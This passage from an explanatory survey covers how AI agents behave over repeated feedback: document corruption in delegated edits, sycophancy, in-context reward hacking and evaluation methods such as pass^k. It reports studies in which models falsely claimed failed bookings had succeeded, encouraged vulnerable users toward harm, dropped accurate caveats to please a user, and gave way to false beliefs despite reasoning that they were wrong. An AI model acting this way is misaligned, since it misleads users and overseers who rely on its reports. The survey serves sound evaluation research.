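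The models lost similar numbers of previously met criteria after self-reflection and after the first round of process-level feedback, but they gained more new ones with feedback. GPT-4.1's net gain was 13 criteria after self-reflection and 208 after feedback. The feedback evidently helped the agents find what was missing but did not make them more careful to preserve what was already right.

Self-reflection gave similar results in MR DRE. Only LangChain's agent improved its coverage. It gained 3 to 4 points, close to the 2.4 points that GPT-4.1-mini gained in the same framework. The other agents stayed about the same or got worse.

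Earlier studies disagreed about the value of self-correction. Madaan and colleagues (2023) and Shinn and colleagues (2023) reported that models could improve their work through repeated self-feedback. Huang and colleagues (2023) and Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models often failed to recognise their own mistakes without external feedback pointing to them. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* summarises this work as showing that the main difficulty is finding errors rather than correcting them. Tyen and colleagues found that models could correct reasoning errors when given the errors' locations.

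Writing reports, as research agents do, is a different kind of task, but the same distinction applies to the official's brief, where the missing words are easy to restore once someone points them out.

### Where repeated revision levels off

A simple formula shows how gains and losses add up over many rounds. Let c be the share of criteria the current version meets, b the break rate and i the share of all unmet criteria that the agent gains in a round. Then

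next coverage = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)i

The first part is what the agent keeps, and the second is what it adds. Coverage stops changing when losses equal gains, that is, when cb = (1 − c)i. Solving for c gives

long-run coverage = i ÷ (i + b)

This is the same balance as in the chain with repair, with i as the repair rate and b as the rate of new errors. The table applies it to the three models' rates in the second round of process-level feedback. Coverage here is the unweighted share of criteria met, so it differs from the scores above.

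| Model | Share of unmet criteria gained (i) | Break rate (b) | Coverage after the second round | Long-run coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.5% | 18.6% | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2% | 23.6% | 59% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.5% | 9.0% | 75% | 78% |

The last column is calculated from the study's rates, not measured, and assumes that those rates stay constant. On that assumption, further rounds would bring little change. Each round would close about half of GPT-4.1's remaining gap to 54% and about 40% of DeepSeek's remaining gap to 78%.

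Two rounds are too few to show that the rates are constant, and GPT-4.1's rates changed between them. In the first round, it met 36.9% of the criteria it had previously missed and broke 16.9% of those it had met, which would give a long-run coverage of 69%. DeepSeek's first-round rates give 75%, close to the later estimate. The formula therefore supports DeepSeek's advantage better than it supports any exact figure for GPT-4.1.

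The long-run level depends only on the ratio of i to b, so developers can raise it as much by halving the rate at which revisions break good content as by doubling the gains from new material. With half its second-round break rate, GPT-4.1 would level off at 70% instead of 54%.

MR DRE's incorporation rate of over 90% can't replace i in this formula, because that rate counts only the items the user requested. In the earlier example, the agent satisfied the official's one request but gained only one of four missing points, so its incorporation rate was 100% while i was 25%.

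### Twenty edits with nobody checking

If nobody points out what is missing and the agent has no source to restore it from, i is zero. The formula then becomes p^n, where p = 1 − b is the chance that a piece of content survives each round.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) created nearly these conditions in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their test, DELEGATE-52, which appeared in April, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and computer code. Each editing task pairs an instruction with one that reverses it. In one example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back together in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the merged file should match the original.

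With this design, people do not have to write a correct answer for each task. Programs written for each kind of document compare the content of the result with that of the original. In a recipe, changing "200 g of butter" to "0.2 kg" does not affect the score, but changing it to "800 g" lowers the score considerably.

Laban and colleagues had 19 models make ten such round trips per document, or 20 edits. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model saw only the latest documents and the next instruction. Nobody corrected its mistakes. The best three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%.

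The last column of the table shows how much would have remained after ten round trips if each model had lost the same proportion on every trip as on its first. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this is 0.968^10, or 72%.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | First loss repeated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
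| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |

All five models kept more than the simple calculation predicts, so their losses slowed down but did not stop. In a longer test, GPT-5.4's score fell to about 59% after 100 edits. A short test can also miss differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost equal scores after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

### A few large errors

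Although average scores fell gradually, most individual documents did not lose content a little at a time. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. These failures accounted for at least 80% of the total loss for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55%.

This uneven damage may explain why the average losses slowed. Documents that are hard for a model tend to fail early, while easier ones stay nearly intact, just as a mix of easy and hard tasks makes the average hazard fall. The tests also repeated some edits to reach ten round trips, and a document that has survived an edit once may be more likely to survive it again.

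Rare large errors are harder for users to catch by checking a few early results. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in only 14% of runs by the end of the first round trip, so most users who checked then would find nothing seriously wrong. Frontier models' errors are also harder to spot because these models mostly introduced errors into existing content, while weaker models mostly deleted it. A user may overlook a wrong amount in a ledger because, unlike a missing row, it doesn't change the length of the file.

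Python code was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98% on it after 20 edits, and Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports an average loss below 1%. But across all 52 domains, even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11. The models generally did better on code and highly structured text than on prose. Laban and colleagues connect this with training, because developers can automatically check whether code works and reward the model accordingly. They did not test this explanation, but it is a good reason not to judge an agent's work on a policy brief by its work on code.

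Longer documents were also damaged more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 60% of those ten times as long. Removing irrelevant files from the model's input raised final scores by roughly 3 to 8 points for the four models tested. Both effects were much smaller after only two edits.

### Would better editing tools prevent the damage?

In the main test, the models had to print the whole document after each edit, which could introduce errors in any line. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The tools lowered scores by an average of 6 points. GPT-5.2's final score dropped the least, from 66% to 63%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 72% to 68%.

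This does not show whether agents with good editing tools would do better. GPT-5.4 still wrote files out itself about half the time, which carries much the same risk as printing the document. It used code alone for 45% of edits, compared with 10% for GPT-4.1. A tool that replaces one passage without changing the rest of the file would reduce the risk, though it would help less with tasks that reorganise a whole document.

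Laban and colleagues call their set of tools basic. Microsoft, where they work, adds in a note that it does not represent production systems, which can use checking loops and specialised tools to reduce the damage. This is plausible, since MR DRE's edit plans show that a change in procedure can preserve much more content. But Microsoft sells such systems, and it gives no measurements in the note of how well they work.

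Two later tests with other designs also found that agents have trouble preserving documents over several changes. *DocOps* (July 2026) used 210 document tasks and found that performance fell substantially when agents had to keep track of earlier changes and preserve a file's structure. *WordEval* (November 2026) tested eight agent systems on edits in Microsoft Word, and even the best scored lower on tasks that combined several edits. Neither test repeats DELEGATE-52's round trips, so they don't measure how much newer models have improved on that test. Improvement on DELEGATE-52 has been rapid so far. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 15% after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 72%.

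### What round trips leave out

A round-trip score combines two edits, so it can't show which of them caused the damage. A model could also get a high score despite doing the first edit badly, if that edit is easy to reverse. Laban and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-5.4 judge more than 12,000 individual edits. The models attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of cases but only part of it in 17%, so some scores may be too high.

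Other features of the test probably make the damage look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Few people ask for 20 major reorganisations of a document without looking at the result. A user who compares each version with the last can restore lost content, which makes i greater than zero. The test also covers only edits that a second instruction can reverse, so it leaves out requests such as "make this brief more persuasive".

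Every instruction in DELEGATE-52 is complete from the start, but in practice users often leave out part of what they want and add it later, as the official did with the request for evidence from outside London. An earlier paper by Laban and other co-authors, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), reported that models perform significantly worse over several turns of conversation. Laban and colleagues expect that adding such conversations to DELEGATE-52 would increase the damage, but have not yet tested this.

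## When the agent learns to please the user

The models in those tests damaged documents by accident. An agent can also remove accurate content because the user likes the answer better without it, in which case the user is unlikely to complain. This is a form of sycophancy, in which a model gives users the answers they want at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model may agree with a false claim, praise weak work or shift its advice towards the user's opinion.

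### Why users approve of bad answers

User ratings carry some information about quality, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why users may approve of a bad answer. People like answers that support their views. They often rate an answer before its harmful effects appear, and they don't see everything the system did to produce it. Some may reward harmful behaviour on purpose.

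Most of these reasons could apply to the official's brief. An official who supports low-traffic zones may prefer "cut road injuries by 35%" to the same figure with its limits stated. The official rates the brief before the committee votes, and long before anyone can count injuries. If the agent leaves out a result, an official who hasn't read the paper won't notice.

Suppose the agent's first brief is accurate this time. It reports a 35% fall in injuries inside the zones and no clear change on the boundary roads. The official has already promised residents a scheme and hopes for a strong case for it.

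| Round | The official's reaction | The boundary-road result in the next version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likes the brief and wants the main benefit first | Moves from the headline to the second page |
| 2 | Likes the new opening and wants shorter caveats | Shrinks to "effects elsewhere were limited" |
| 3 | Finds it much clearer and wants a single page | Moves to an endnote |
| 4 | Is very happy and wants fewer notes | Disappears |

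Each request is reasonable, and the official never asks the agent to hide anything. The final brief contains no false statements, and its citations are correct. But the committee won't learn that the study found no clear benefit on the main roads. The agent could have cut something else, or told the official what the last edit would remove.

### Raising the score without retraining

The model's weights stayed the same during those four rounds, as they do in any single session. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to represent. In in-context reward hacking, a model with fixed weights does this by responding to repeated feedback.

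An agent can learn to please the user in two ways. In output refinement, the agent keeps rewriting the same output to get a better reaction, as with the official's brief. In policy refinement, the agent changes how it acts. For example, if the official complains whenever the agent reports that it could not open a source, the agent may start citing papers from their abstracts without mentioning that it could not open the full text.

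*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from the same period, led by Alexander Pan, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement. The experiment used simulated people, and the tweets became more toxic as engagement rose, a side effect that the engagement score did not count.

Pan and colleagues tested whether a score can drift away from the quality it should measure. One copy of a model revised college application essays, while another copy scored each version and suggested improvements. The experiment ran for five rounds with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Human raters separately scored the versions using the same criteria.

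With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kinds of score kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the raters thought its later essays were better than its earlier ones.

A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay on its own, gave scores close to the human ones, so using a model as the judge was not enough to cause the inflation. The inflation appeared when the writer and the judge had seen the same history, and the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant when they had seen different amounts of it. This is a good reason to use a judge that has not followed the revisions, provided that it also sees the sources.

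These models are old, and the more recent evidence comes from programming. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty tests for their code and found that even the latest models often changed the code to fit the wrong feedback. In an earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly optimise code for an easily computed measure of performance. In 73.8% of the optimisations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the measured score improved but performance on the real task did not.

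### When user ratings train the model

Retraining can turn such a habit into the model's normal behaviour. Williams and colleagues studied this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. In each cycle, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the approved replies more likely, and the updated model started the next cycle.

In one test, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. Within a few cycles, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Users of a search agent are in a similar position because they rarely see its steps.

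In another test, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as drug use. Only users whose descriptions suggested they were easily led approved when the chatbot encouraged them to act on these urges. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simplified example shows how targeting raises approval. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users approve only of encouragement, and the other 98% approve only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98% approval, one that encourages everyone gets 2%, and one that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets 100%. A developer who looks only at average approval would see a small improvement.

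Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding standard safety training examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the data worked better in some tests. In the booking test, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

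The results show what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real users would give them. Williams and colleagues wrote the rules under which harmful replies earned approval, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. The 2% result is their strongest defence against this objection, because it requires only a small minority of users to approve of harmful replies.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the preferences of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. El and Zou report that harmful content increased in nine of ten cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful.

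Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts had the largest relative increase, 189%, but rose only from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though the audience preferred the trained model there too.

Real people chose the trained Llama's sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so in this case the gains from training on a simulated audience carried over to people. But false product claims had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, too little to explain most of the preference. Training on approval had evidently also made the pitches more appealing in harmless ways.

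### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Ratings from real users contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment gave no figures for how much the ratings had contributed.

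OpenAI missed the fault for several reasons:

- Its tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of the tests for release tracked sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users approve of flattery, they will rate it highly in the trial as well as in training. The expert testers' judgement was more independent, though they could not measure what bothered them.

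In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it before release. It has since promised to add one and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

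### How long do models hold a correct position?

Newer models still give way when users keep pushing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in September with a simulated user that held a false belief and never changed its mind. Each turn, the user replied to the model's answer with a new one-sentence argument. The conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the model stated the false belief as a general truth, which Tang and colleagues call a collapse.

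The table shows the share of conversations that had ended in collapse by a given turn. One hundred questions assumed a false fact, and another 100 assumed a stereotype.

| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 10 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
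| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include two to eight questions per model on which the first answer already lacked the correct fact. On the rest, the model started with the right answer. A five-turn test would have missed most of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses.

In a conversation about the false belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek correctly explained that sensors in the road detect metal, but gave way at turn 12. In its written reasoning at that turn, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Among the cases where models gave way on false facts and Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of Gemini's and DeepSeek's cases and 50% of Claude's.

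Tang and colleagues conclude that the models chose to please the user. Their finding rules out simple ignorance in many cases, but it is weaker evidence about motive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced its answer.

Emotional appeals were the most effective kind of pressure, weakening the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 22% for plain disagreement. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

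Few real users would argue for 25 turns, and those who did might accept a good explanation. The simulated user was also much more persuasive than a fixed script. DeepSeek collapsed by turn five in 50% of conversations with the simulated user, compared with 20% with scripted objections. These rates therefore measure resistance under heavy pressure, not how often models would collapse in ordinary conversations.

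### Making models firmer without making them cold

An agent that never deferred to the user would also be a poor assistant. The official is entitled to decide how long the brief is and what comes first, and may have evidence that the agent lacks. A good test of sycophancy has to distinguish yielding to pressure from accepting a good reason.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built such a test, also in September. In each of 500 invented situations, a simulated user and a model sent each other five messages. In one example, a team leader is frustrated about a missed deadline and wants to accuse a colleague of causing it deliberately. The model should maintain that nobody has shown it was deliberate if the leader only insists, but change its view if the leader produces a message in which the colleague admits it was. In both cases, the model should acknowledge the leader's frustration.

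Another model judged each conversation on two scales, one for sycophancy and one for failures to respond properly to the user, such as ignoring or distorting what they had shared. Across eight models, sycophancy appeared in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the situations designed to provoke it. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply.

Pulipaka and colleagues then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. In one version, they told the model to put accuracy first, and in another they combined accuracy with guidance on warmth. The table shows the share of conversations that failed.

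| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, poor response to the person | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, poor response to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models but made their replies colder. With this prompt, the judge never found a model refusing to revise its view when the evidence called for it. The combined prompt avoided the coldness and still cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models that received it. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the combined prompt by hand for their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

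When a user wants help with a policy brief, accuracy matters more than warmth, but choosing between them is harder when the user wants help with a bereavement or an illness.

The failure rates overstate how often sycophancy would occur in daily use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each situation and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. That model was also one of the eight tested. About two-thirds of the failures under the ordinary prompt were mild enough to fix by correcting or removing one clause. But a small fault can grow when an agent builds on it, as happened with the three missing words in the official's original brief.

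Neither *SPINE* nor *FIGS* tested agents that search for sources. Such an agent could reread the London study when the official objects, which might make the agent less likely to give in. It could also search for documents that support the official's view and cite them when it gives in.

### When users change along with the system

A system can also influence the users whose feedback it learns from. An official who receives only favourable briefs may come to expect them, and the official's next ratings will reflect that. The exposure loop in ranking changes which sources can collect clicks, but here what users want also changes.

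*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general framework for models whose predictions affect the data used to evaluate or retrain them. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data produced after it is deployed. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to those data, so retraining on them would not change it.

Suppose a system predicts how many favourable studies officials want in a brief and then supplies that number, x. Reading the brief affects what they want next time, and they now ask for a + bx studies on average. If developers retrain the system to minimise squared error, its next prediction will be that average:

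next x = a + b × x

The stable point is a ÷ (1 − b). Each retraining multiplies the distance from this point by b, so the predictions settle if b is between −1 and 1. In the table, both systems start at eight studies and have a stable point of four.

| Retraining | Weak influence: next x = 2 + 0.5x | Strong influence: next x = 1.5x − 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 |
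| 3 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 24.25 |

The gap of four studies halves each time if influence is weak, but if influence is strong, it grows by half each time until the agent has no studies left or the officials lose patience.

*Performative Prediction* proves more generally that repeated retraining settles if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

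*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews ways to make retraining more stable, including smaller changes at each step. In the example, this helps only if the system overshoots. If officials reacted against one-sided briefs, making b −1.5, moving only halfway to each new average would multiply the gap by −0.25, and the predictions would settle. But with b at 1.5, halfway steps still multiply the gap by 1.25, so the predictions keep drifting, only more slowly.

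A stable system isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can be far from the one with the lowest performative risk. For example, if officials' wishes became more alike as briefs became more one-sided, the system could reduce its average error by supplying more than four favourable studies, because its users would be easier to predict. In either case, the error measures only how well the system predicts what officials want, not whether the brief is accurate.

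### Recommenders that change their audience

Recommender systems, which choose what to show in feeds, raise the same problem. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observe in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users or by changing who uses it and what they like. A news feed full of inflammatory stories, for instance, may drive moderate readers away and leave an audience whose clicks are easier to predict.

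A system optimized only for the next click has no incentive to do this, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues found that the way developers select systems can bring the incentive back. They trained several recommenders in parallel in a simple simulation and regularly replaced the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. Users' interests then shifted earlier, faster and further than with ordinary training. A recommender that happened to make its users more predictable scored better later, so the process was more likely to copy it. A company that tries several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best ratings after a month could create the same incentive.

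Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating systems among different groups of users, so that no system would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the recommender simulation.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed estimating such changes before release. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict how preferences would shift under a new recommender. In simulation, a recommender that optimised long-term engagement drew users' preferences towards the same point, and one that optimised only immediate engagement did so to a lesser degree. A third, penalised for shifting preferences too far, still produced engagement but caused smaller unwanted changes.

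### Which changes are legitimate?

The penalty requires some way to judge how much change in users' preferences is too much. Carroll and colleagues compare how preferences change under each recommender with how they would change if users saw random content, which they treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They accept that this will also penalise some harmless changes.

Penalising the agent for changing users' views would penalise good changes too. An official who opposed low-traffic zones might read the study of 113 schemes and change their mind. The agent would have caused a large shift, but through sound evidence. Krueger and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from what they want to prevent, and give the example of a collision warning in a car, which changes drivers' behaviour so that its own predictions don't come true.

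The size of a change therefore can't show whether it was manipulation. How the agent produced the change matters more, and so does whether the user would still endorse it after seeing what the agent left out. In the four rounds of approval, the official could decide whether they still endorsed the change if the agent showed them the deleted boundary-road result beside the final brief.

It is also uncertain how much unwanted change real systems cause. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had measured this for recommenders. Their own simulated users followed rules the researchers had chosen. The GPT-4o episode shows that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy outside a simulation, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published no data on whether it had changed what users wanted.

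## How to evaluate an agent whose behaviour changes with feedback

Before releasing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions and on real users, but neither test revealed that the model flattered users. Fixed questions leave out the user's reactions, and a user's approval is a poor measure of accuracy. Anyone testing a search agent has to deal with both problems.

Scoring only the first answer can also favour the agent that does worse after feedback. Suppose agent A's first version of a brief meets 70% of the criteria and agent B's meets 60%. In each round of feedback, A fixes 20% of the criteria it was failing and breaks 20% of those it was meeting, while B fixes 30% and breaks 10%. B leads by 66% to 62% after one round and by 72% to 54% after three.

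Users' comments on another agent's work don't solve this. The official asked about boundary roads because the first brief left them out. If a new agent's first brief covers them, the comment no longer applies, and no log records what the official would have said instead.

### Tests without live users

The cheapest kind of test has every agent answer the same questions from the same saved documents, as in the re-ranking experiments on 830 hard questions. Differences in the results then come from the agents, not from changes on the web. But no user responds to the answers, and the test loses its value if the questions leak. In December 2025, one agent's results were removed from *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, because the agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test.

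A simulated user can react to whatever the agent produces, and developers can repeat the same situation hundreds of times. The results apply to real users only if the simulated users behave like them.

Replay estimates how a new system would have performed from logged sessions with an old one. It extends the propensity weights used for clicks to a whole series of choices:

weight of a session = product over rounds of (chance that the new system makes the logged choice ÷ chance that the old system made it)

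Replaying logs from an old system to evaluate a new one requires that the old system chose partly at random and recorded its probabilities. Suppose the old system chose with equal probability in each round between editing one sentence and rewriting the brief, and the new system always edits. After one round, half of the logged sessions match the new system's behaviour, and each counts twice. After ten rounds, only one session in 1,024 matches, so a log of 10,000 sessions contains about ten usable ones. Matches are far rarer for an agent that writes freely, because it almost never produces the same brief twice. Replay therefore works best for short series of limited choices, such as which of two rankers to use.

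### Tests with live users

Interleaving, which Joachims and colleagues used to compare rankers, merges two systems' results into one list. It needs fewer users than most live tests because each user compares both systems. But it can compare only the retrieval stage, since a brief that alternated between two agents' sentences would be incoherent. It is also of little use for evaluating later rounds, because the user's next query reflects what both rankings showed.

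A randomised trial gives some users the new agent and others the old one. Developers should keep each user on the same version across sessions, because stored notes and changed expectations carry over from one session to the next. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs about 10,000 users in each group to detect a rise in success from 50% to 52%, but only about 400 to detect a rise to 60%. If developers retrain both versions on everyone's feedback, each group affects the other's agent, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the change.

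Most trials end after days or weeks, but a false note in the agent's memory or a shift in what users want may take months to affect results. A long-running holdout keeps a small group of users on the old version for those months. But dissatisfied users leave, so the two groups may gradually become less comparable. Developers also can't justify withholding the fix for a serious fault just to preserve the comparison.

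### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that can write a good brief may not do so reliably. Two measures with confusingly similar names separate capability from consistency:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1^8, or nearly 100%, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Pass@8 suits code with good tests, because a program can pick out the attempt that works. Pass^8 suits an agent that writes one brief for each of eight officials, because each official sees only one attempt.

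*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents and introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. A language model plays a customer with a hidden instruction, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging two other items. The agent has to update the shop's or airline's database while following the company's rules. A program then checks that the final database matches the only correct outcome and that the agent gave the customer the required information. An agent can get a perfect score and still break the rules, for example by making the correct return without asking for the required confirmation.

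GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and failed often on others.

Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by running a task n times and calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten runs, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain no failure, so the estimate for that task is 20%. An agent with a 90% success rate will sometimes succeed in all ten runs, which gives an estimate of 100%. Over many sets of ten runs, its estimates average 43%, which is its actual chance of succeeding in eight independent runs. The method needs at least k runs of each task.

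Successors to τ-bench are harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a banking test in which the agent must find the relevant rules among about 700 documents. The best model succeeded in about 25.5% of single attempts, and its reliability fell sharply over repeated attempts. Sierra, which developed both tests and sells customer-service agents, identifies the model as GPT-5.2 in *τ³-Bench* and reports that success rose only to about 40% when the agent received exactly the documents it needed. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. Newer models do better. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a comparison of models, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first on the banking test with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7%.

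Sierra also corrected older tasks that had ambiguous instructions or wrong expected actions. These flaws can make a reliable agent look unreliable, so another Princeton page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, scores agents on a cleaned subset of tasks.

Consistency alone isn't enough, because an agent that leaves out "inside the zones" every time is perfectly consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats consistency as one of four parts of reliability, along with robustness when conditions change, the ability to recognise a likely failure, and the severity of failures.

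### The 2026 study of longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested how reliability changes with task length. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks, with three attempts per task in each of two agent programs, and completed 23,392 runs. The table shows results for the simpler program, averaged over the models. Partial credit is the weighted share of a task's parts that the agent completed correctly.

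| Estimated time for a person | Success in one attempt | Partial credit, software | Partial credit, web research | Partial credit, document processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The decline was steepest for software, and there was almost none for document processing, where work that takes a person 45 minutes may need only four to eight actions by an agent. Web research fell in between. For these tasks, a program checked for expected names and for quantities within an accepted range. It might well have passed a brief that gave the correct figure of 35% but the wrong area.

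A buyer who tested models only on short tasks could have chosen a worse one for long tasks. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest, where MiniMax M2.5 still reached 82.8%. The second agent program added a scratchpad for notes, but none of the ten models earned more partial credit on long tasks with it.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, but their figures support this only for some weak models and not for the strong ones. They treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as about four times as long as a short one. If errors were independent, DeepSeek V3's success rate of 92.9% on short tasks would fall to 0.929^4, or 74%, on the longer tasks, but the measured rate was 84.8%.

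They also report that, for the best models, success varied about 2.5 times as much on long tasks as on short ones, and call this a sign of capability. Most of the increase follows from the lower success rate on long tasks. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which is largest at a success rate of 50%. MiniMax's success rate falls from 93.9% on the shorter half of the tasks to 83.2% on the longer half, and that drop alone raises the variance 2.4-fold. The success rates are therefore more informative than the variance.

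### Simulated users compared with real ones

Most multi-round tests depend on simulated users, and two studies from early 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people.

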